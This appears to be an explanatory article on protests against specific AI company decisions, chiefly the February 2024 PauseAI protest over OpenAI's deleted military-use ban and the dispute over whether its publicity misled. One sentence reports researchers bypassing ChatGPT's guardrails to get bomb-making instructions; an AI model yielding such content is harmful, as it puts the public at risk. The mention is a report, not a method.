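# Protests Against Specific Decisions by AI Companies

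## What AI companies promise, and who protests when they change course

Since 2018, people inside and outside AI companies have protested against specific decisions those companies made. The protests have usually been about military contracts, though one campaign was about a late safety report. Employees have signed letters and held sit-ins at offices, campaigners have picketed, and customers have cancelled subscriptions. Nearly all the cases involve OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, or Google, whose main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. In most cases, the company had earlier made a public promise about its own conduct or its customers', and the protesters tried to hold it to that promise.

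### Protests about a decision and demands for a pause

People protesting a specific decision can point to what a company did and when, and ask the company to reverse it or put it right. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to development of the most capable AI models, organised such a protest in London on 30 June 2025. According to the group's event page, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without the testing report it had promised. PauseAI made three requests, most of which Google could have agreed to on its own. It asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which government agencies and outside evaluators were testing each model and when.

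The same page gives PauseAI's "ultimate goal" as a moratorium on frontier development, a general demand that does not depend on what Google did with Gemini. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in February 2026, by the organisers' count in *One year of PauseAI UK*. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told them that people with very different worries had all come to say "slow down". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered an October rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, where protesters called for a freeze on rapid development and new rules from Congress. In November, some 150 people gathered there to ask for a treaty between the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. One of them, a former software engineer, said that if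 a single company slows down, its rivals take the lead, and that the same is true of countries. If he is right, no company could usefully grant this demand alone, whereas OpenAI could quickly restore a deleted clause to its own rules.

Organisers call the two sorts of demand the small ask and the big ask. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, the movement's separate American organisation, uses the first term in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* for the narrow demand tied to the news of the day, and the second for the lasting demand behind it. For PauseAI, the big ask is always a pause in AI development.

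A single protest can combine objections to a company's specific decisions with broader concerns, so protests are not always easy to classify. PauseAI (2024) advertised a protest at OpenAI with both a warning about human extinction and the slogan "Stop working with the Pentagon!" According to the Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* (2026), dozens of people demonstrated outside OpenAI's developers' conference in 2026 to demand an end to AI surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons and soaring San Francisco rents. A few weeks earlier, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests had carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. Bishop (2026), in *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, described that visit as one stop in a national campaign against AI expansion.

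### Six kinds of promise

How much protesters can use a broken promise against a company depends on the kind of promise. The kinds below are listed from easiest to hardest for a company to drop.

A usage policy is a company's published set of rules on what customers may do with its products, which the company can change alone at any time. Because the policy binds customers, it is awkward to accuse the company of breaking it. OpenAI can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but no outsider has comparable power over OpenAI when it changes them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, allow the company to grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions". The attached changelog has 14 dated entries since February 2021, ten of them from the first two years, which seems consistent with the description of the updates as occasional in OpenAI's *We’re updating our Usage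 Policies* (2026). The changelog is not much help in finding out what changed. Its entry for 10 January 2024 mentions only clearer wording and "more service-specific guidance", but that rewrite also removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported.

Published principles describe the company's own conduct, so protesters can at least say that the company broke them. The best-known example is Google's 2018 AI Principles, which until February 2025 listed weapons and some surveillance among the uses Google would not pursue. Here too, the company can change the text on its own, and outsiders have little besides publicity to enforce it. In its 2026 *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI rules out support for mass domestic surveillance and for the use of force without appropriate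 human judgment. It also warns that the way it implements these commitments "may evolve", and compares the process to common law, in which past cases guide later ones. The comparison is generous to OpenAI, because a court is independent of the parties and usually publishes its reasons, whereas OpenAI would decide its own cases and share the precedents "with the company". OpenAI's usage policy now holds national-security customers to these principles as well, which lets OpenAI enforce them against those customers but gives the public no way to enforce them against OpenAI.

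The OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of its mission and principles, uses stronger language. In it, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and commits to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But it has no clause on who may amend it or who could sue over it, so formally it may be no harder to drop than a usage policy. The difference is that OpenAI staked much more of its reputation on the Charter. Elmore accepts this difference, calling the Charter OpenAI's "actual guiding document" and a change to the usage policy "a lot less bad". Even so, OpenAI has restated its purposes more than once. Fortune (2026) traced changes in the mission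 statement through the company's filings since 2016, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, found that April's new statement of principles was less concerned with AGI than the company had once been.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, often to governments, that no law enforces. Google, OpenAI and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and PauseAI's page on Google also cites promises to the White House in 2023 and an international code of conduct. Because several companies signed the same text, none of them can quietly reword it, but any of them can interpret it loosely or stop complying. A government can then complain in public or threaten to legislate, but it can't take the company to court for breaking the promise. The accord that President Trump and several AI companies signed in September 2026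 is also voluntary, and it leaves the companies to enforce it themselves, or "self-police", in a phrase quoted by the Los Angeles Times.

A contract term is harder to escape, because both sides must agree to change it and either can sue over a breach. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified work at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that its contract, together with technical controls that OpenAI runs itself, protects its limits better than the usage policies other laboratories had relied on. On 2 March the two sides added wording against domestic surveillance. The blogger Zvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that when the Pentagon wanted looser terms from Anthropic, a rival developer, it had to request a modification, and it backed the request with threats. A contract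 therefore constrains even a very powerful customer, up to a point.

A contract does much less for the public. Outsiders cannot enforce a contract between a company and an army, and they may not be able to read it. The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but American procurement law generally gives contractors limited room to do so. Protesters who want a contract cancelled face a further difficulty, because they are asking the company to get out of a promise it made to its customer.

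A legal duty is the only kind of commitment that a company cannot change on its own. Legislatures make and amend it, though companies can lobby them, and regulators and courts enforce it whether or not the company still supports it. Legal duties written for AI developers are recent, and their reach is still in dispute. Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament whom *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the primary architect of the EU AI Act, argued at a PauseAI gathering that the Act's code of practice could extend to models that companies deploy only internally. At the February 2024 protest, Elmore told VentureBeat that self-governance was "not enough" and that the companies needed external regulation.

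### The protesters

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute inspired the name, and that the institute is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI and its national organisations, PauseAI US and PauseAI UK, reject lawbreaking.

Sam Kirchner organised protests in early 2024 under the name No AGI. PauseAI would accept AGI if someone could build it safely, whereas No AGI opposed building it at all, partly because Kirchner thought people would lose the meaning they find in work. According to a PauseAI US statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, No AGI came before Stop AI, the civil-disobedience group that Kirchner started later in 2024 with Guido Reichstadter. Both men had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out"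 over tactics.

QuitGPT urges people to stop using ChatGPT. A loose coalition of activists started it in early 2026, before the Pentagon contract, over donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to the pro-Trump fundraising committee MAGA Inc. (Schwartz, *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*). Futurism reports anger at immigration enforcement as another motive and cites an early claim of 700,000 supporters. By 2 March the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but that total includes people who only shared boycott messages (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), so it is a poor measure of how many customers OpenAI lost.

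The No Tech for Apartheid campaign opposes Project Nimbus, a $1.22 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers* (2021), more than 40 organisations launched the campaign on 13 October 2021, a day after The Guardian published a letter in which over 500 employees of the two companies opposed the contract. Employees and outside groups have worked together on the campaign from the start.

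Company staff, mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, have also acted without any campaign group. They have no permanent organisation across the cases and tend to come together around a letter or petition.

### What each side can use, and what it can lose

Outsiders can embarrass a company, switch to a competitor and lobby politicians. Employees can withhold work that the company needs, and skilled engineers are presumably harder to replace than subscribers. *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* recalls that organising inside Google had already pushed the company to drop one Pentagon contract. Outside protesters recognise this leverage. At the February 2024 protest, VentureBeat found them pleading with OpenAI's engineers, who were leaving the building for the day, to quit.

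Employees also hear about decisions before the public does, but they see little of how customers use the technology. Jackie Kay, a research engineer at DeepMind, said in the same report on Google workers that staff have little oversight of what cloud customers do, for understandable privacy reasons. She asked what assurance staff therefore had against military abuse.

Employees who protest risk losing their jobs. Google fired 28 people after the No Tech for Apartheid protests of April 2024. The campaign said some of them had not taken part directly in the sit-in, but Google told Fortune (2024) that every one of them had disrupted work inside its buildings.

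A lawful picket takes up an outsider's evening, but civil disobedience can lead to arrest or jail. Some 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026, and *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the protest ended in arrests. In November 2026, San Francisco police arrested and cited four Stop AI members who had blocked Anthropic's doors, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Reichstadter had gone to jail in December 2025, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. Even groups that obey the law can suffer by association. After someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, journalists found that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said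 he had never been a member, and Elmore complained to Goldman of being "smeared".

### The cases by date

- 2018: Google employees oppose Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for the analysis of drone footage.
- October 2021: Google and Amazon employees, joined by No Tech for Apartheid, call for an end to Project Nimbus.
- 12 February 2024: PauseAI and No AGI protest at OpenAI over its military-use policy and its work for the Pentagon.
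- April 2024: No Tech for Apartheid holds a sit-in at Google over Project Nimbus.
- From February 2025: Google DeepMind staff object to the removal of the weapons pledge from Google's AI Principles.
- 30 June 2025: PauseAI protests at Google DeepMind in London over safety reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- From the end of February 2026: QuitGPT campaigns against OpenAI's new Pentagon contract.
- 10 August 2026: Students occupy OpenAI's office in Washington.
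- 14 August 2026: "Rogue Day" demonstrators enter OpenAI's office in Bellevue.
- Week of 28 September 2026: Protesters at OpenAI's developers' conference demand that it keep AI away from the military.

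## The February 2024 protest at OpenAI over its military-use policy

On Wednesday 10 January 2024, OpenAI published a rewritten usage policy that dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, without pointing out the removal. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it that Friday. A month later, the change was the main grievance in the publicity for a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, although the organisers had begun planning the protest before OpenAI revised the policy.

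### The old rule and the new one

The Intercept quoted the main phrases of both versions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* included screenshots of them.

| | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" on the list of banned activities | "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm |
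| Armed forces | "military and warfare" on the same list | No mention |

The new text is slightly wider on weapons, since it covers their use as well as their development. The real loss is in the last row, where the old rule banned a whole field of activity and the new rule bans only what hurts somebody. On a plain reading, the old rule forbade an army clerk from using ChatGPT to draft a purchase order, and the new one does not.

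The old rule was more ambiguous than it looks. It listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, so a lawyer could have argued that it never covered a purchase order, which carries no such risk. The Intercept read it more naturally, as seemingly ruling out any official use by the Department of Defense or another country's armed forces. OpenAI had never settled the matter. When The Intercept asked in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban, given growing interest from the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies, the company would not say. The Intercept also looked through the custom chatbots OpenAI offered and found signs that American military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork. It is therefore hard to say how much military use the old clause prevented, although it gave outsiders a clear sentence to quote.

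### What OpenAI said about the change

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept by email that the company had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users worldwide could now build their own chatbots with its tools. He described the principle "Don't harm others" as "broad yet easily grasped".

The Intercept asked whether that principle ruled out all military use, and Felix declined to say. He replied that OpenAI disallowed certain acts by anyone, "including by the military": developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaching the security of a computer system. His reply left open whether armies could use ChatGPT for their other work, which includes a great deal of planning, translation, logistics and analysis.

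Felix added in a later email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", and that the new wording was meant to provide clarity and "the ability to have these discussions". This second reason explains the deletion much better than readability does. "Military and warfare" is only three words long and its general meaning was clear, so OpenAI could have kept the phrase in a shorter, more readable page.

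### What critics thought the new wording allowed

Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the policy's emphasis had moved from safety to legality. She pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, including developing weapons, so a policy based on flexibility and compliance with the law constrains them far less than an outright ban. She added that language models are biased and often make things up, and that relying on them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. OpenAI had reason to know of the danger, since Khlaaf had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use. Her point about accuracy applies much more strongly to models that help choose targets than to software that looks for bugs.

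Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, focused on OpenAI's change of wording from "military and warfare" to "weapons". She thought the new wording would let OpenAI support an army's "operational infrastructures" as long as the work was not weapons development, narrowly defined. She saw a weapon as one part of a larger system that includes command and control, and thought it would be "disingenuous" for a company to help run that system while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons.

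This seems to be the most serious of the objections, because the uses that fall into the gap are realistic. Palazzolo gave two examples of military uses of OpenAI's models that the new policy would still allow: helping analysts interpret data and writing software. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* then described what data analysis can mean in a war. Ukraine had built and imported software that quickly showed artillery crews where Russian targets were, so they could fire much faster. It isn't obvious whether a model inside such software would be helping to "use weapons", and Felix's answers do not settle the question.

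Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called it "a notable moment" to drop the words, given the use of AI systems to target civilians in Gaza. She also said that the vague new language raised questions about enforcement. She and Suchman both brought up Microsoft, a large defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools. An army might therefore be able to get OpenAI's models without dealing with OpenAI.

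The Intercept conceded that nothing OpenAI then sold could directly kill anyone. It worried that the tools could help with tasks one or two steps removed from killing, for an institution whose main purpose is lethality. Readers who think that some military work is benign, or that democracies need strong armies, as OpenAI itself soon argued, will not find that worry decisive.

### The work OpenAI disclosed

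The first details came on 14 January, when Engadget updated *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) with a statement that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on.

Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, gave an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos that most later accounts drew on. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that she confirmed the DARPA project and said OpenAI had held initial talks with the American government about helping to prevent suicide among veterans. She said the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it would exclude uses that were "very much aligned with what we want to see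 in the world". The ban on using OpenAI's technology to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people would stay. Stars and Stripes (2024), a newspaper for the American armed forces, noted that she gave no further details of either programme.

Neither project sounds much like warfare. The DARPA work was part of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that automatically find and fix software flaws. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with it. OpenAI announced that it was taking part in August 2023, five months before it deleted the ban, so it did not need the deletion to join this project.

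OpenAI's explanations are not fully consistent. If the old rule was the blanket prohibition Makanju described, OpenAI had joined a Pentagon programme despite it. In its written statement, however, the company said only that it "was not clear" whether the old wording would have allowed such work. When The Washington Times (2024) asked whether DARPA had violated its rules, OpenAI replied that it had made the changes to provide clarity and thwart danger. The newspaper had reason to ask, because in October 2023 a DARPA programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, had told a conference that researchers he funded had bypassed ChatGPT's safety guardrails and got it to explain how to make a bomb.

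Even if the old wording was unclear, OpenAI could have kept the ban and added exceptions for defensive cybersecurity and veterans' health, which would have covered everything it had disclosed. Instead it removed the whole clause. This is probably the protesters' best argument, because the change went well beyond the two projects OpenAI used to justify it. In OpenAI's defence, a list of exceptions would have been clumsier, and the company might have had to revise it for every new project. But Makanju's other remarks suggest that OpenAI was thinking beyond the two projects. She told an interviewer that the company's current focus was on American security agencies, that Washington had not asked it to limit its cooperation with foreign militaries, and that "democracies need to be in the lead on this technology".

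The industry's attitude to military work had also changed. Semafor described Google employees' 2018 protest against a Pentagon project as the peak of Silicon Valley's opposition to the Department of Defense, and said that Google had since earned hundreds of millions of dollars from defence contracts. OpenAI was following its competitors some years later.

### How a general protest acquired a military theme

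By the time Makanju spoke in Davos, PauseAI US was already preparing to protest at OpenAI. The day after the protest, Elmore described the preparations in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of forum posts she began in 2022. She had started planning "a generic OpenAI protest" about a month and a half ahead, so around the New Year, before the policy changed. PauseAI's list of past protests also includes an earlier one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May 2023, the month the group was founded.

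When the news about the policy and the Pentagon broke, Elmore and her helpers made it the protest's small ask and used it as a "news peg" for the press release and other media materials. Reporters need a reason to cover a protest in a particular week, and a company's recent deletion of a ban on warfare gives them one in a way that a general fear of AGI does not.

Despite that history, the organisers may have been sincere about the military. Elmore told VentureBeat, "I would be so happy if they ended their relationship with the military," and called it "a really important boundary". But the protest was already planned before the military story arose, and Elmore wrote that it was "still on" regardless, so OpenAI could not have ended it by giving way on the policy.

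There were two versions of the small ask. Elmore recalled it as rolling back OpenAI's policy change, but PauseAI's public announcement went much further, demanding that OpenAI "end its relationship with the Pentagon and not take any military clients". OpenAI could have restored the old clause and kept working with DARPA, as it had from August 2023 to early January 2024. To satisfy the announcement, it would have had to leave the AI Cyber Challenge and end the talks about veterans.

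The announcement mentioned neither project. It cited a TIME report of 17 January that OpenAI would be taking the Pentagon as a client, but didn't say what the work would be. This omission led Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, to accuse the organisers of misleading people. PauseAI's main argument was that nobody could trust a company that rewrote its own ethical limits when they became inconvenient.

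Much of the rest concerned AGI. PauseAI said that over 33,000 people had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and it cited two of Altman's own remarks to argue that the time to brake had come. He had once said that developers should brake if their models were improving for reasons they did not fully understand, and in another interview he had called predicting a model's capabilities a "fun guessing game" for his staff. Altman could fairly reply that developers can have some understanding of why a model improves even if they cannot predict exactly what it will be able to do. Still, he had set the condition himself and had not said how anyone would know when it was met.

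The announcement also misquoted the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, replacing "most" economically valuable work with "all". The error slightly strengthened PauseAI's next point, which was Kirchner's argument about the loss of meaningful work.

### The evening of 12 February

The protest ran from 4:30 to 6 p.m. on a Monday outside OpenAI's Mission campus in San Francisco, with a companion event planned in Britain. PauseAI US did most of the organising and worked with Kirchner's No AGI. In a later statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US said the protest had followed its usual standards of lawfulness and nonviolence. VentureBeat put attendance at "dozens".

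The protest took place as engineers, the audience the organisers most wanted, were on their way home. Palazzolo's newsletter had reportedly given the protesters some reason to hope that staff would listen. According to Semafor, it warned that the policy change might reopen the argument about safety inside OpenAI that had contributed to Altman's brief removal the previous November. VentureBeat did not report any employees joining the protest or quitting.

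The two groups' wider demands left OpenAI little room to compromise. Elmore wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Kirchner wanted nobody to build AGI at all. He suggested research on whole brain emulation, which would reproduce the workings of a human brain in a computer, because he thought it would keep "human thought at the forefront of intelligence". OpenAI could not agree to Kirchner's demand without giving up its purpose, which is to build AGI. Elmore's demand was compatible with that purpose in the long run, but a global pause would need the agreement of every other developer and probably of several governments.

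In her argument that evening, Elmore connected the Pentagon issue to how OpenAI is governed. She said Altman had bragged in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and then in November "they couldn't fire him". The board had in fact fired him that month, but he was back in charge within days. At Davos in January, Altman described the board as "sort of just neglected" (Chan and Keaten, 2024). Elmore saw the same pattern in the usage policy, with OpenAI telling the public that something limits it, but the limit not holding once it becomes inconvenient. She asked what the point of such policies was if they didn't stop OpenAI doing whatever it wanted.

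The two cases differ more than Elmore suggested. The board had the formal power to remove Altman and used it, but could not keep him out, which is alarming if anyone was relying on the board to stop him in an emergency. OpenAI met no resistance it had to overcome in changing its usage policy, which it had revised several times before. The board's failure is therefore better evidence for Elmore's conclusion that AI companies need outside regulation. The policy change was easier to explain on a placard and more recent, having happened one month before the protest rather than three.

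### Coverage, and OpenAI's reply

Elmore expected the small ask to matter mainly to the media. She wrote that the big ask was "all that most onlookers will ever know about the messaging", but the headlines suggest otherwise. PauseAI's press page lists six reports of the protest. Two of their headlines mention only the military side, including "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests". Two more, including VentureBeat's, mention both the military and AGI. The other two, from NewsBytes and Futurism, refer only to AI protesters or a boycott of AI. None mentions AGI alone. PauseAI chose which reports to list, and many people read past headlines, but someone who saw only these six would have associated the protest with the Pentagon at least as much as with a pause.

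The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* called AGI the protesters' main concern and the policy change part of the reason for the demonstration. It also said OpenAI was reportedly working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, while VentureBeat said only that OpenAI had taken on the Pentagon as a client. The vaguer description had been circulating since January, when Tangermann's *OpenAI Axes Ban on Military Contracts, Reveals Deal With Pentagon* mentioned only a "deal" in its headline but explained in the text that the work was on cybersecurity and veteran suicide.

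It is unclear whether the Pentagon story brought more people to the protest or only more reporters. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* counted about a dozen people at a rally for a general pause outside OpenAI that May, compared with "dozens" in February. But the May rally took place on a Monday morning, when fewer people are free, and it also had news events to draw attention to it, a product launch and the upcoming summit in Seoul.

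OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to the protesters. Neither VentureBeat's report nor The Decoder's includes a comment from the company, and its known explanations of the policy all date from January, when it was replying to journalists. OpenAI did not restore the ban, though by October 2025 its usage policy prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", which is stricter about weapons than the January 2024 text. Four months after that version took effect, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work.

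## Was the February 2024 protest message misleading?

The day after the protest, an argument about its publicity began on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Samin (2024) accused Elmore, herself an effective altruist, of misleading people about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. Samin and Elmore agreed that early versions of the announcement contained a false statement, which Elmore corrected before the protest, but they disagreed about the corrected text. Little in that text was literally false, but it probably led some readers to think OpenAI was helping the Pentagon fight.

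### The "charter" error

Early publicity said that OpenAI had changed its "charter" to work with the Pentagon, when it had actually changed its usage policy. The mistake made the accusation much more serious. Companies often revise their rules for customers, but rewriting the Charter to win a customer would suggest that OpenAI was willing to change its stated purpose for money.

Elmore traced the error to the press release, which she had drafted weeks before the event. She had quoted the real Charter early in the drafting and then began using its name for both documents. Her proofreaders missed the mistake, and the wording spread to other materials. She also repeated it aloud and half convinced herself that OpenAI had crossed a more serious line than it had.

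When she noticed, she spent hours finding the places where the word had appeared, replacing it with "usage policy" and adding an asterisked note that an earlier version had been wrong. She also told the protesters' group chat, but that could not reach people who had only seen a flyer or the public event page. The error does not seem to have spread to the main press coverage. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* correctly named the usage policy, and The Decoder referred to OpenAI's terms of service.

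The correction was prompt and open, but it changed little besides the name of the document. The announcement's main argument was still that OpenAI was revising its "ethical and safety boundaries" for convenience. That accusation fits a change to the Charter much better than a change to customer rules. Elmore later commented on Samin's post that if she had been thinking more clearly, she would also have removed the language implying hypocrisy.

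### Samin's objection to the corrected text

Samin called the charter error an honest mistake and said it was not his subject. He thought that even the corrected announcement would make people believe OpenAI had changed a document so that it could start doing military work. His case rests on four claims:

1. The usage policy never barred a separate contract with the Pentagon. It covered OpenAI's public service, and the company could always have made other agreements outside it.
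2. The known work was cybersecurity for open-source software, with DARPA, and talks about preventing suicide among veterans.
3. OpenAI still banned the use of its services to develop weapons or hurt people.
4. Readers of the announcement, which left out the nature of the work and the surviving ban, would assume that OpenAI was helping with combat or weapons.

He considered OpenAI reckless and did not object to protesting there. He encouraged others to attend, went himself, and said he would not have written the post if the organisers had returned to the general protest they first planned.

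### Did the old policy stand in the way?

There is good evidence that OpenAI could have worked with the Pentagon without changing its usage policy. It was already taking part in DARPA's competition while the ban was in force. The Pentagon could also have gone through Microsoft, which told The Intercept (2024) in April that Microsoft's usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a Microsoft contract. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" when it later negotiated for ChatGPT, so the Pentagon evidently expected a contract to set its own terms.

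Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, made a related argument in reply to Samin. He wrote that terms of service are a commitment by users to a company, and rarely the reverse. He argued that if LessWrong's terms asked users not to send too many automated requests, the site would not be promising to refuse service to anyone who did, and it had made exceptions for search engines and others. He therefore found it somewhat deceptive to present OpenAI as having gone back on a commitment.

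But Samin went too far when he attributed the change mostly to readability and treated it as irrelevant to OpenAI's military work. OpenAI connected the two, both in Felix's remark to The Intercept about "the ability to have these discussions" and in its statement to The Washington Times that the old policy had left work like the DARPA project in doubt. Even if the deletion removed no legal obstacle, without it OpenAI would have had to explain to journalists and its own staff any contract that its published rules seemed to forbid. The press made the same connection as the protesters, as in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024).

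Habryka's comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a limit on automated requests protects a website's servers, whereas OpenAI had judged "military and warfare" dangerous enough to list among activities with a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI had never promised to keep the clause, so saying that it broke a promise is too strong. Still, people could reasonably take the clause as a sign of what OpenAI considered unacceptable, and ask why that had changed. To that extent, Samin's flat statement that these "were not OpenAI's ethical and safety boundaries" seems wrong.

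Elmore replied in the comments that confusing the two documents had made "a huge difference" to the severity of the accusation, but none to the small ask that OpenAI stop working with militaries. She was right about the ask, since somebody who opposes all military work by AI companies has the same reason to protest whichever document changed. But her reply doesn't address Samin's main complaint, that people had the wrong idea of what the military work was.

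### The known work and the surviving ban on weapons

Samin described the disclosed projects correctly, though he sometimes wrote that OpenAI was "only" doing this work, which nobody outside the company could know. Bloomberg had reported "a number of projects including cybersecurity capabilities", so there may have been others. The best later evidence supports him. In April 2024, after a presentation about possible military uses of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, became public, a spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI had no partnerships with defence agencies to use ChatGPT or its programming interface for such purposes. That is the company's own account, but nothing public in early 2024 contradicted it.

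He was also right that the ban on weapons had survived. But he had just argued that the usage policy did not limit what OpenAI could do under a separate contract, and if that is true, the surviving ban did not limit it either. Samin accepted this, writing that even the old policy would not have stopped OpenAI from developing weapons for the Pentagon. The ban therefore offered some reassurance about what soldiers might do with ChatGPT, but very little about what OpenAI might agree to build for them.

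Elmore said she had mentioned the weapons ban in other communications, where she asked how anyone could know that the next change wouldn't lift it. That is a fair question, and including it would have made the announcement more accurate and more persuasive.

### What a newcomer would have understood

In the announcement, PauseAI first wrote that OpenAI had deleted its ban on "military and warfare", which it described as an example of "activities that have a high chance of causing harm". PauseAI put those last words in quotation marks, but the policy's phrase was "high risk of physical harm". PauseAI began the next sentence with "Then" and reported that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client.

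A commenter called Jason, replying to Samin, said that "client" is vague, so readers look for its meaning in the previous sentence, which mentions warfare. He thought an ordinary reader would very likely imagine traditional military activity. He said that if he had known almost nothing about AI safety, received the flyer and later learned what the work was, he would probably have stopped listening to the organisation. He added that the mix-up between the charter and the usage policy did not change this.

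Samin also had evidence from people he spoke to. Three participants told him the next day that they were surprised to learn what the work was. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they thought military uses of OpenAI's technology might be helping Israel. These are only a few people from a crowd of dozens, and Samin, who made the accusation, collected their accounts himself, so we can't tell from them how common the misunderstanding was.

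Elmore's concession carries more weight. She replied to Jason that she had perhaps suffered from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining how a text reads to someone who knows less than its writer. It had not occurred to her that people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. Her proofreaders, who were as immersed in the issue as she was, had not warned her.

In the comments on *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, she defended the omission by saying that an advocate can't keep adding text as one can in an online essay. She also thought it would confuse people to say that this particular work might be good, when her point was that OpenAI should not cross certain boundaries at all. Limited space would excuse the omission on a placard, but the announcement ran to several paragraphs and included an argument about whether people would find meaning in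 life without work, while adding "for cybersecurity" after "client" would have taken two words.

The protest message could have been accurate without weakening the argument. At the end of January, Samin told Elmore that the text could be read as saying that OpenAI was helping with "offensives", and contrasted it with a more careful version. In that version, OpenAI says it is working with DARPA on cybersecurity, outsiders do not know whether it is also working on weapons, and its governance would not stop it from doing so. The careful version is longer but, if anything, more worrying than what PauseAI published.

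### Would fuller information have kept supporters?

Samin proposed a general test for this sort of publicity. An organiser should want people to become more willing to attend as they learn more about the situation. If the details drive supporters away, the message probably worked only because they didn't know them. He reported that a housemate lost interest in the protest after a short conversation about the facts, and he thought the pro-Palestinian activists might also have stayed away if they had known them. The three surprised participants are a more complicated case, because they would gladly have come to a general protest about the race to build AGI. With fuller information, they might have stopped supporting PauseAI's small ask but still supported its big one.

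The test is useful because organisers can apply it before they publish, and it doesn't require anyone to judge their motives. But the result depends heavily on which details people learn. The ones Samin listed all favour OpenAI. A well-informed person would also have known that the company had declined to say whether its ban on harm covered all military use, and that it wanted to discuss further national security work. Those details would have made some people keener to protest. The result also depends on what the person objects to. Someone who opposes all ties with armies would still protest after hearing about DARPA, but someone who opposes only AI weapons may not.

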